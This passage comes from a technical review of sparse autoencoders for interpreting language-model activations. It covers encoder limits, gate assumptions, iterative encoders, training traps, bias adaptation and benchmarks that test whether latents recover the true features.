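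They also prove a limit for one hidden layer, however wide, when feature strengths can be positive or negative. With M features in d dimensions, the relative error on some singleton is at least √(1 − d/M), which is about 90% for 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. The proof uses the fact that ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for any number t. The difference between the network's outputs for a feature and for its negative is therefore a linear function of the input, apart from biases that stop mattering at large strengths. A linear function of 768 numbers cannot recover 4,096 independent strengths. The argument doesn't apply when strengths are non-negative, and in that case the three-colour encoder recovers every singleton exactly.

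A gap above zero may also be harmless on typical inputs. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, one layer of ReLU gates finds the correct set of active features with high probability, provided that the dictionary has low coherence and the encoder's rows are close to the true directions. Each active feature then interferes only slightly with each absent one, and a suitable threshold removes the interference. This doesn't conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' theorem, which is about encoders that must succeed on all sparse inputs, including the rare ones where interference is worst.

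### How large the gap is in practice

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They compared a standard SAE encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer, and with methods that optimise the code separately for each input. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and estimated feature strengths, after matching latents to features.

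| What the method is given | Result |
|---|---|
| The true strengths, as training targets | The widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE |
| The true dictionary | The MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimising each code scored highest |
| Neither | The SAE, the MLP and optimised codes in the SAE's dictionary scored about the same, while full sparse coding scored over 10% higher |

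The first row is the clearest evidence of an architectural limit, since both encoders were trained on the correct answers. The difference between them was even larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. In the last row, better codes hardly helped because the SAE's dictionary was wrong.

The size of per-input optimisation's advantage is harder to interpret. The strengths came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half of them were negative. An encoder that ends in a ReLU can't produce negative strengths, while the sparse-coding methods can. Comparing the SAE with the MLP avoids this problem if both end in the same nonlinearity.

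On activation vectors from GPT-2, the MLP encoder had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 compared with 0.061) and used fewer active latents (31 compared with 36). Its latents had a median automatic interpretability score of 0.83, compared with around 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative sparse-coding method. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't require a simple encoder. But Bricken and colleagues worry that a strong encoder might extract features the network itself can't use. The interpretability scores don't measure this, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the network never uses it.

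### Dimensions needed for a linear read-out

The encoder's task becomes easier as the number of dimensions grows, because the features interfere less. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions linear and nonlinear methods need to recover M features, of which k are active. Nonlinear recovery needs a number that grows like k log(M/k). A linear read-out needs at least about (k²/log k) log(M/k), a bound from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. With a million features and 100 active, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for the nonlinear method and 20,000 for the linear one. A typical language model has a few thousand, which is enough for the nonlinear method but too few for the linear one.

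Both figures leave out the constants in the formulas, so they are only rough guides. The linear bound is also a worst-case result, because it requires a small error on every combination of 100 features, including combinations where all the interference has the same sign.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead what suffices for one fixed set of active features with high probability. The directions are random, the strengths are at most 1 in size and independent of the directions, and the read-out takes the dot product of the activation vector with each feature's direction. Without noise, every strength estimate is within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of dimensions d satisfies

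d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

The number of dimensions required by this formula grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, whereas the worst-case requirement grows roughly with k². But for 100 active features, the reduction isn't large once the constants are included. The formula requires about 15,300 dimensions to keep all one million errors below 0.5 with 99% probability.

A gate can be useful under much weaker conditions, because it doesn't have to classify all million features correctly. Suppose 100 features of strength 1 are active and the directions are random in 4,096 dimensions. The interference on each latent is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A threshold of 0.7 would find about 97 of the 100 active features and wrongly turn on about four other latents, for an F1 of 0.97. In 920 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.33. The same threshold would then wrongly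 turn on about 17,000 latents, and no other threshold would raise the F1 above about 0.25. One-layer encoders therefore have a disadvantage near the nonlinear limit, but they can work well far below the 20,000 dimensions of the worst-case estimate.

This favourable result depends on the features having equal strengths. In 4,096 dimensions, an additional feature of strength 0.3 would exceed the threshold on only about 0.5% of the inputs that contain it. The result also assumes random directions, but features with related meanings may have much more similar directions, and if they tend to occur together, their interference won't cancel.

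### The shape that each architecture assumes

Choosing a gate means making an assumption about how features are arranged. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show this in *Projecting Assumptions* by describing each gate as a projection, which replaces the pre-activations with the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, this set contains all vectors with no negative entries. TopK also requires that at most k entries be positive. The permitted set determines the region of activation space in which each latent can fire.

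| Gate | Where a latent fires | What the gate assumes about features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | A half-space | A flat boundary separates each feature from the rest |
| TopK | A union of pyramid-shaped regions | Features differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

Flat boundaries fail when a feature depends on the length of the activation vector, or when it lies along part of a ring, as some days of the week do. TopK can handle some curved arrangements, but its fixed k suits a mixture of simple and complex features poorly. The five rays are a small example of both problems, because a single threshold fails when strengths vary widely, as does a single k when the number of active features varies.

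*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur et al., 2025) tested these predictions on clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 scores for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the others. When clusters had different numbers of dimensions, TopK poorly reconstructed those with more than k dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU adapted the number of active latents to some extent.

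An alternative, SpaDE, measures the distance from the activation vector to each latent's learned prototype. It converts these distances into non-negative strengths that sum to 1, most of which can be zero. Each latent can therefore fire in a limited region around its prototype, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE had high F1 scores on both the easy and the difficult cluster.

A cluster differs from a ground-truth feature in a sparse sum because the vectors that contain a feature needn't form a compact group. The feature for tennis, for example, may occur with thousands of combinations of other features. Because SpaDE's strengths sum to 1, its reconstruction is a weighted average of decoder directions plus a constant offset. It therefore needs at least two latents to represent one feature that varies in strength, while an ordinary SAE needs one. The experiments support the claim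 that an encoder should match the data, but they don't show that SpaDE is better at recovering features from sums.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues distinguish absolute gates, such as ReLU, from relative gates, such as TopK. A TopK latent can have a large positive pre-activation and still stay off because k other latents have larger ones, an effect they call rank interference. This makes an inactive TopK latent hard to interpret, because the feature may be absent, or it may be present at its usual strength on an input where other features are stronger.

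### Encoders that revise their first answer

A classical sparse coder improves its code step by step. At each step, it subtracts the current reconstruction from the activation vector, compares what is left with every decoder direction, and adjusts the latents' strengths. Once one latent explains part of the input, that part no longer adds to the strengths of the others, so repeated steps can produce explaining away.

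When the colours had strengths (2, 1, 0), the one-layer encoder missed colour 2. Each further step in the calculation below takes the dot product of the residual with each of the three directions, adds it to that direction's current strength, and sets negative results to zero.

| Steps after the first pass | Latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.75, 0) | 0.19 |
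| 2 | (1.88, 0.75, 0) | 0.05 |
| 3 | (1.88, 0.94, 0) | 0.01 |

One iteration is enough to turn on the missing latent, and with more iterations the strengths converge to the correct values. Iteration can also work at realistic sizes if the dictionary is correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA, a fast iterative algorithm, with the true dictionary and found near-perfect recovery at every scale they tested, even for combinations of features that hadn't appeared in the training data. SAEs did much worse on new combinations because their encoders had adapted to the ones in training.

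However, when Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave FISTA the dictionary an SAE had learned, it didn't close the gap. They conclude that the dictionary is the main obstacle, which agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' experiment in which neither the codes nor the dictionary was known. The encoder could still be an indirect cause, because an SAE trains its dictionary on the codes its encoder produces, and poor codes can lead to a poor dictionary.

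Training with an iterative encoder might therefore help more than adding one afterwards. Vompa compares two such designs. IHT-SAE starts with an ordinary TopK code and corrects all the latents' strengths together, keeping at most k active latents after each step. MP-SAE starts with no active latents and adds them one at a time, choosing the latent that best matches the residual. The table shows how much of the variance in the activation vectors each SAE explained, and how much the model's loss rose when Vompa replaced the vectors with the SAE's reconstructions. CLIP is a vision model, and Qwen3-4B is a language model.

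| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, rise in loss | Qwen3-4B, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Both designs clearly helped on CLIP. On Qwen, MP-SAE more than halved the rise in loss, but with 16 steps of IHT-SAE the loss rose more than with a single TopK pass. Vompa attributes the difference to the strengths of the features. In the language model, a few were enormous, and a greedy method can remove these before fitting weaker ones. All the SAEs explained about 99.9% of the variance on Qwen, so variance explained is a poor measure of how well they preserve what the model uses. None of these measures tests feature recovery directly.

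Vafaii and colleagues propose BeFOND, a design with no trained encoder. It repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is on, and latents with overlapping directions suppress one another, an effect called explaining away. On synthetic data, BeFOND recovered the true feature directions better than every SAE in the comparison, and its lead grew as the features overlapped more. Removing the interactions between latents made recovery worse at high overlap, which is good evidence that explaining away caused part of the gain.

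On Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK 0.748 on a test of whether a researcher can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. The difference was much smaller for detecting a known concept with a single latent, where BeFOND reached 78.9% accuracy and the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data reached 77.4%. Vafaii and colleagues also tested another iterative method, which updated its codes for each input but trained its decoder with a standard optimiser. It scored 0.685 on the first test and 75.1% on the second, worse than the one-pass SAEs. So iteration alone doesn't explain BeFOND's results on a real model, and the rule for learning the dictionary probably matters at least as much.

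## Whether training reaches the right dictionary

When a trained SAE contains the wrong features, either a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one, or training has failed to find the right one. On synthetic data, we can tell which by comparing the true dictionary's loss with the trained SAE's. If the trained SAE has the lower loss, better optimisation won't help. This was the case for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAE with five active latents. If the true dictionary has the lower loss, training got stuck or stopped too early.

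### Convex in the encoder, convex in the decoder

On a convex loss, every local minimum is a global one, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a worse one. An SAE's loss isn't convex, but Tang and colleagues prove that the approximate loss described earlier, which counts only inputs with a single active feature, is piecewise biconvex. They divide the possible encoders into regions where each feature turns on a fixed set of latents. Within each region, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed.

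Even with one feature and one latent, the loss is not convex in the encoder weight e and decoder weight d together. The loss is (1 − de)², which is convex in each weight separately. However, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both have zero loss, while their midpoint (1.5, 0.75) has a loss of about 0.016.

Training can stop at a partial minimum, a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. An example from Tang and colleagues has two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. Latent 1 has encoder row (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), so it fires on both features. Latent 2 never fires. The SAE returns (½, ½) for either feature, and the total loss is 1, while a correct dictionary would have a loss of 0. Latent 2 could fix this, but it gets no gradient because it never fires.

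They claim in Theorem 3.6 that whenever some encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent fires on several features, there is such a trap, a partial minimum with the same division. The proof has a gap, because it shows that the gradient of each encoder row has no component along the row, but not that the rest of the gradient is zero.

In the two-feature example, let m₁ and m₂ be the weights of the features in the loss, which depend on how often and how strongly each occurs alone. Each round of re-optimising the decoder and then the encoder multiplies the merged latent's response to feature 2, relative to its response to feature 1, by m₂/m₁. With equal weights, the merged latent stays. If feature 2 has half the weight of feature 1, this relative response halves each round, and the latent ends up representing feature 1 alone. No partial minimum with a merged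 latent exists in this case, so the theorem is false as stated. The lasting problem in this example is that latent 2 remains dead, so feature 2 still has no latent.

To explain absorption, Tang and colleagues also prove that if one latent can detect a family of related features, a different encoder can give one member of the family its own latent and leave the rest to the original (Theorem 3.8). This shows that an encoder can produce the absorbed pattern, but not that training will produce such an encoder. The L1 calculation for parent and child features is a better explanation, because it shows that absorption lowers the loss.

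Resampling, a common remedy for dead latents, restarts them in directions that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Tang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE with 131,072 latents and about 123 million activation vectors. Resampling after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss than ordinary training. This supports the view that dead latents hold training back, but the model's true features are unknown, so the experiment can't show whether the revived latents matched them.

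### Anchoring latents to known directions

Many wrong dictionaries have zero approximate loss, so Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring. The researcher chooses k known feature directions and adds a penalty on the squared distance between these and the first k encoder rows and decoder directions. The other latents train as usual, but there are fewer wrong solutions they can reach.

The anchoring experiments used synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active on 1% of inputs, so about ten were active at a time. The SAEs had 16,000 latents, and anchoring used 100 of the true feature directions. For runs with anchors, the table covers only the other 900 features. A feature counts as recovered if some encoder row has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with its direction.

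| SAE | Recovered, no anchors | Recovered, with anchors | Mean best cosine, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205, 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237, 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983, 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981, 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982, 0.985 |

Anchoring helped a little, but the choice of gate mattered far more, and the number of active latents, k, also mattered. With k = 32, a TopK SAE recovered every feature with or without anchors. With k = 64 it recovered 93.9% without anchors and 93.4% with them, and with k = 128 it recovered 86.7% and 88.0%. Lowering k towards the true number of active features therefore improved recovery more than supplying a tenth of the true features as anchors.

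In a separate table for the same setting, the paper reports that an anchored ReLU SAE recovers 85.5% of the features with a mean best cosine of 0.292. If 85.5% of the cosines were above 0.95, the mean would be at least 0.81, so the table must use a much lower threshold or contain an error.

The experiment on real data used 30 class averages of CLIP image embeddings as anchors and the averages of all the ImageNet classes as the directions to recover. Anchoring raised the mean best cosine of a TopK SAE from 0.517 to 0.851. But a class average is a stand-in for a feature of the network, and it mixes everything that images of the class have in common. If the averages resemble one another, latents anchored to a few of them will also score well on the rest.

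### Firing rates and feature frequencies

A perfect latent fires exactly as often as its feature occurs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) asks whether, conversely, forcing a latent to fire at the right rate leads it to learn a feature.

They generated inputs with three active features each, drawn from 128 or 65,536 random directions, and trained SAEs whose latents all fired at a chosen rate p. The SAEs recovered the features when p lay in a band around the features' frequency f, an effect that Chen and colleagues call neuron resonance. In d dimensions, their theory puts the band at roughly

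f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, df)

where the symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The band is wide when there are many dimensions and narrows when d falls below the square root of the number of features.

A selective latent can learn a feature through a feedback loop. Suppose a latent's initial direction is slightly closer to feature i than to the others. If it fires only on the inputs with the largest projections onto that direction, inputs containing feature i will be over-represented among them. Each update moves the latent towards the inputs on which it fires, and so towards feature i, which increases the over-representation. If the latent fires too often, most of those inputs don't contain the feature, and the updates move it only weakly towards feature i. If it fires too rarely, it may respond only to inputs where feature i occurs together with something else.

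The band applies to a latent's direction, not to which inputs it fires on. For a feature that occurs on 0.1% of inputs, the upper limit √f is about 3%. A latent that fires that often has a precision of at most about 3% for the feature, even if its direction is perfect. A researcher would have to ignore the latent's weak activations to get a usable detector.

### Group Bias Adaptation

Nobody knows the feature frequencies of a real model, so Chen and colleagues spread the latents over many firing rates. Their algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), works as follows:

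1. Divide the latents into groups, and give each group a target rate. By default there are ten groups, with targets that fall in equal ratios from 10% to 0.01%.
2. Train the weights by gradient descent on the reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty, while holding the biases fixed.
3. Record how often each latent fires and its largest pre-activation.
4. At regular intervals, for example every 50 training steps, check each latent. If it fires more often than its target, lower its bias by 0.01 times its largest pre-activation.
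5. If it almost never fires, raise its bias by 0.01 times the group's average largest pre-activation.
6. Clear the records and continue training.

Biases stay between −1 and 0. If a latent fires less often than its target, its bias doesn't change unless it almost never fires, so the target is an upper limit on how often it fires. Step 5 protects against dead latents.

Chen and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for a simpler version with a single group. Its main premises are:

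- **Data.** Every input has exactly s active features, chosen at random and equally strong, where s stays constant as the number of features n grows. The full version of the theorem allows more general strengths.
- **Directions.** The feature directions are random, with independent normally distributed entries.
- **Firing rate.** The rate p is at least about 1/n and at most about the smallest of n^(−(1+1/s)/2), n^(−2/s) and d/n.
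- **Width.** The SAE has at least about n·p^(−s) latents.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, with high probability, every feature has a latent that points almost exactly along it after a constant number of training steps. Unlike the uniqueness theorems, this result is about what a training algorithm finds, not just which dictionaries fit the data.

The theorem requires a very wide SAE. Chen and colleagues describe the required width as linear in n for a fixed rate p, but p can't stay fixed because its upper limit falls as n grows. With three active features (s = 3), p can be at most about n^(−2/3), so the SAE needs at least about n³ latents. For the 384 features in one of their experiments, that is 57 million latents, but the experiment used 1,024. With 40 active features, the requirement grows faster than n²¹. The theorem shows that random starting points and selective latents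 *can* be enough for recovery, but it doesn't explain why much smaller SAEs succeed.

### Tests of bias adaptation

GBA has an advantage when the number of active features varies between inputs. In one test, Chen and colleagues used 128 features in 42 dimensions, with 3 active on half the inputs and 20 on the other half. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

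| Method | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| TopK, k = 20 | 98.4% |
| TopK, k = 30 | 24.2% |
| TopK, k = 50 | 23.4% |
| GBA, targets from 50% to 0.1% | 100% |
| GBA, misspecified targets | 3.9% |

TopK did well only when k matched the number of features active on the densest inputs. GBA did not require guessing k, but it failed badly when its target frequencies were wrong. It still requires an assumption about the data, though assuming that the frequencies lie between 0.1% and 50% is much easier to defend than assuming a particular k.

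On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GBA's reconstructions were about as good as TopK's at the same sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, Chen and colleagues compared a GBA SAE with six existing SAEs that had roughly 300 to 470 active latents. GBA had the lowest absorption score, 0.004, compared with 0.016 for Matryoshka and 0.027 for TopK, and it explained the most variance. Its accuracy at detecting known concepts with a few latents was the lowest of the seven, but the scores were close (0.956, compared with 0.959 for the best). Chen and colleagues trained only the GBA SAE themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training rule.

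### Planted features at a realistic size

*SynthSAEBench* makes the task harder by combining several of the difficulties described so far. On average, 34 of its 16,384 features are active on each input. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child occurs only with its parent and never with a sibling. Features differ widely in how often they occur, and their occurrences are correlated. Each SAE trains on 200 million inputs and has 4,096 latents, so it can't recover every feature.

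Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, in both direction and firing pattern, although their reconstructions were poor. Their average F1 peaked at about 0.88. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs fell in between and were almost equal. In a variant with deeper trees, SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on every measure. But when *SynthSAEBench* made each feature's strength vary widely, L1 SAEs recovered directions best. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision.

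These results cast doubt on the case for better encoders. When *SynthSAEBench* put the same features into fewer dimensions, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, but their directions and firing patterns became less accurate. When features overlap more, a flexible encoder has more ways to build a vector from the wrong latents. Vompa's matching-pursuit SAEs best preserved a language model's behaviour, but they may not have found its features.

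*SynthSAEBench* trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true labels, and the probes averaged 0.980 precision, 0.968 recall and 0.974 F1. A probe has the same flat boundary as a ReLU latent, so the shape of the encoder doesn't explain why SAEs do worse on common features. The remaining explanations are the loss, which rewards hedging and absorption in narrow SAEs, and the training process.

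Evidence suggests that training is partly responsible. At low L0, many latents in Matryoshka SAEs hardly ever fired. The usual remedy trains such latents to reconstruct the error of the whole SAE, but the small inner dictionaries have much larger errors because they contain fewer latents. When *SynthSAEBench* applied the remedy separately to each inner dictionary, fewer latents died and recovery improved. The architecture was the same, so the earlier training had not produced the best SAEs it allowed.

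### Two hundred runs without recovery

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports the clearest conflict between theory and training. It follows a protocol, taken from a published list of open problems, for finding where recovery gives way to merging. The data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Ordinary features occur in 1 in 32 inputs, with strengths between 1 and 2, and an adjustable share of the feature pairs are nested. The SAEs use a ReLU gate and an L1 penalty.

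Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under ten combinations of nesting, penalty and width. None recovered all 256 features, and none contained a merged latent. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median feature's best cosine ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, below the 0.95 needed for recovery. The share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. He calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

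Doubling the number of updates in the best 256-latent setting only raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs across all 165 settings in the protocol, using the usual small random batches. Again, no SAE recovered the dictionary or merged two features. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to recover the whole dictionary, but even in the best setting with 512 latents, only 4.6% of features had a match.

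The absence of merging is weaker evidence than it appears because the protocol defines merging very strictly. A latent can match a single feature at a distance of 0.32 from its direction (a cosine of 0.95), but it counts as merged only if it lies within 0.05 of a combination of two features. The protocol would therefore miss a merged latent that lay 0.32 from such a combination.

The diffuse solution probably has a lower SAE loss than one that recovers the features, so gradient descent may not be at fault. The table gives rough estimates of this loss, which is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The estimates are for data without nesting, where about eight features are active, at the protocol's largest penalty, λ = 0.01. The second row assumes an encoder whose rows equal the true directions, with the same threshold for every latent. The third row assumes a dictionary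 of 64 perpendicular directions and their opposites, all unrelated to the features.

| Dictionary and encoder | Half the squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True directions, ideal encoder | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| True directions, sparse one-layer encoder | About 2 | 0.1 | About 2 |
| Perpendicular directions, one-layer encoder | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

With an ideal encoder, the true dictionary has a lower loss than a dense code in unrelated directions. With a one-layer encoder, the dense code has a much lower loss, because interference between the true features causes large errors in their estimated strengths and the sparsity penalty is far too weak to offset them. If these estimates are roughly right, a better optimiser would have found another diffuse solution.

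The prediction that nested features merge came from a proof about two features and an ideal encoder. Plascencia says his results don't contradict the proof or show that training missed the best solution. They do show that a prediction derived from the optimum of one loss can fail for SAEs that minimise a different one. Predictions about absorption, hedging or merging are safer when the analysis includes the encoder and penalty that researchers use.

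The diffuse phase isn't inevitable either. Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAE learned almost perfect directions from data that also had four times as many features as dimensions. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Tang and colleagues saw a similar contrast between their TopK SAEs, which can't use dense codes and recovered most features, and their ReLU SAEs, which recovered nothing. They attribute the ReLU SAEs' failure to insufficient constraints on sparsity.

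### Different seeds, different latents

Runs with different random seeds often end with nearly the same loss. In Plascencia's study, the final losses of the 20 runs in each setting agreed to three decimal places. The average recovery scores of most SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* also barely changed between seeds. But two SAEs with equal scores can still contain different latents, as Paulo and Belrose found with SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B.

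Chen and colleagues measured this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with six runs of each method and about 66,000 latents per SAE. They counted a latent as reproducible if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some latent in another run. For each pair of runs, they computed the share of reproducible latents among all latents and among those with the highest maximum activations.

| Latents compared | GBA | TopK |
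|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by maximum activation | 3.66% | 3.17% |
| Top 25% | 1.46% | 1.27% |
| All | 0.37% | 0.32% |

About 240 of 66,000 latents were reproducible with GBA and 210 with TopK, so GBA was more consistent, but the absolute gain was tiny. Nearly all the reproducible latents were among the 10% with the highest maximum activations, since the number is the same in every row. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than either by most of the paper's criteria. The shares are far below the 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different models, layers and rules for matching latents.

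The order in which an SAE acquires its latents can produce such differences. In the earlier example, two perpendicular features, a and b, each occur alone with probability p and together with probability q = 3p. With λ = 0.3, a single latent in the merged direction m lowers the loss by 4.05p, while a latent for a lowers it by only 1.96p. The first latent to develop therefore tends toward m. A second latent can then represent either a or b, which brings the total reduction to 4.38p in both cases.

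The random initialization determines whether the SAE learns a or b. One run learns {m, a} and another learns {m, b}, with exactly the same loss, so switching would not improve either one. The same can happen in a large SAE with too few latents, where thousands of rare features would each lower the loss by nearly the same amount. The latents end up representing whichever features develop first.

In this example, a researcher who kept only the latents found in both runs would keep the merged latent m and discard the two that had recovered real features.

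## What can be inferred from the latents of a real model

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the latents. Researchers can still measure how well an SAE reconstructs activation vectors, how easy its latents are to describe, and how editing them affects the model. A good score on any of these measures is evidence of recovery only if an SAE that had recovered nothing would score worse.

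### Good scores without recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on synthetic data. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. But the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

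In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. These percentages understate how well the SAEs describe a typical input, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations in this distribution, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%.

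Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its hard limit allows fewer alternative solutions during training. That limit can't be the whole explanation, though, because BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered about as many features as TopK in Tang and colleagues' synthetic experiments. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka had the lowest direction scores, although it had the highest in the benchmark's own comparison. Training settings probably account for part of the difference between these two results.

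Their claim that more realistic data would only be harder isn't obvious, because their data are already close to the limit for any method. Recovering k active features out of M takes roughly k log(M/k) dimensions. For 20 active features out of 3,200, that is 101 dimensions, and their data have 100. For 160 active features out of 73,728, it is about 980, well below the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

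### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real models in which some parts of the SAE stayed random. One version had fixed random decoder directions and another had fixed random encoder rows. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent to detect a known concept. The editing test swaps latents between, for example, Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model changes the country but not the language.

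| SAE | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On an automatic interpretability test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. About 30% of the latents with random encoder rows scored above 0.7.

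The abstract's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. It uses the best baseline for each measure, the random decoder for detection and the soft-frozen one for editing. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

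Despite their names, the baselines also learn something in training. An SAE with a random decoder can still train its encoder, so its latents may fire on the right inputs even though their directions are meaningless. A soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, which lowers that maximum to 0.31. Variance explained fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681, so the editing test evidently doesn't require accurate directions.

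On some layers, the editing test hardly distinguishes between SAEs. Its score averages the success of the intended change and the absence of unintended ones, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527.

The interpretability test has a different weakness. Its score barely drops when a latent misses many examples of a rare concept. In the test, a language model reads a description of the latent and predicts which of 100 text sequences activate it. Fifty do, and the other 50 are random sequences that don't. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of sequences and its latent misses half of these. The 50 non-activating sequences would then contain an average of only 0.25 missed cases. This explains how Jin and colleagues could cut absorption by two thirds without changing their interpretability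 score.

TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to these measures, and Korznikov and colleagues call the advantage an artefact of the synthetic setup. But if the measures can't detect recovery, they also can't show that TopK failed to recover features. The paper sensibly recommends training the three baselines alongside any new SAE, using several seeds, and looking at the gap on each measure separately.

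### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Researchers can check Dorrell's optimality condition on a real SAE without labels, because it depends only on the angles between latents and on the inputs for which each latent is off. He applied it to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. About 3,700 latents were active often enough to test. None of their 14 million pairs violated the condition, nor did any of the larger sets he sampled, of up to 100 latents.

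He then applied the same SAE to activation vectors from other layers, and the number of violations grew with the distance from layer 8. When he tried other texts, English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. The violating pairs tended to be nested. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active on every input that activated a latent for words like "as".

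Passing the test is consistent with a local optimum of the training loss, but it isn't evidence of feature recovery. Absorbed latents pass it, while correct latents for a parent feature and its child fail. On a large dataset, a pair can also pass because of a single suitable input.

Failed tests are more useful because they show that the dictionary is no longer optimal for the new data, so descriptions of its latents may not carry over. One latent responded to islands and beaches on web pages but to nested indentation in code. The clearest violations in a related test on the residual were also in code, where the dictionary left out whitespace patterns that would have improved the reconstruction.

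### Labels that are too broad

If latents correspond to a model's own concepts, they should help a classifier learn from few or noisy examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, using activation vectors from Gemma-2-9B. It compared classifiers trained on selected latents with five standard methods trained on the activation vectors. For each dataset, it chose the method that did best on validation data, first with the SAE classifiers among the options and then without them.

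Under ordinary conditions, SAE classifiers were chosen over the other classifiers on 14 datasets, but including them as candidates slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also did not improve the average when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations, logistic regression usually generalised better than the SAE classifiers.

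This is stronger evidence about usefulness than about recovery. Logistic regression can learn any direction directly, so even a perfect dictionary might help it very little, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge.

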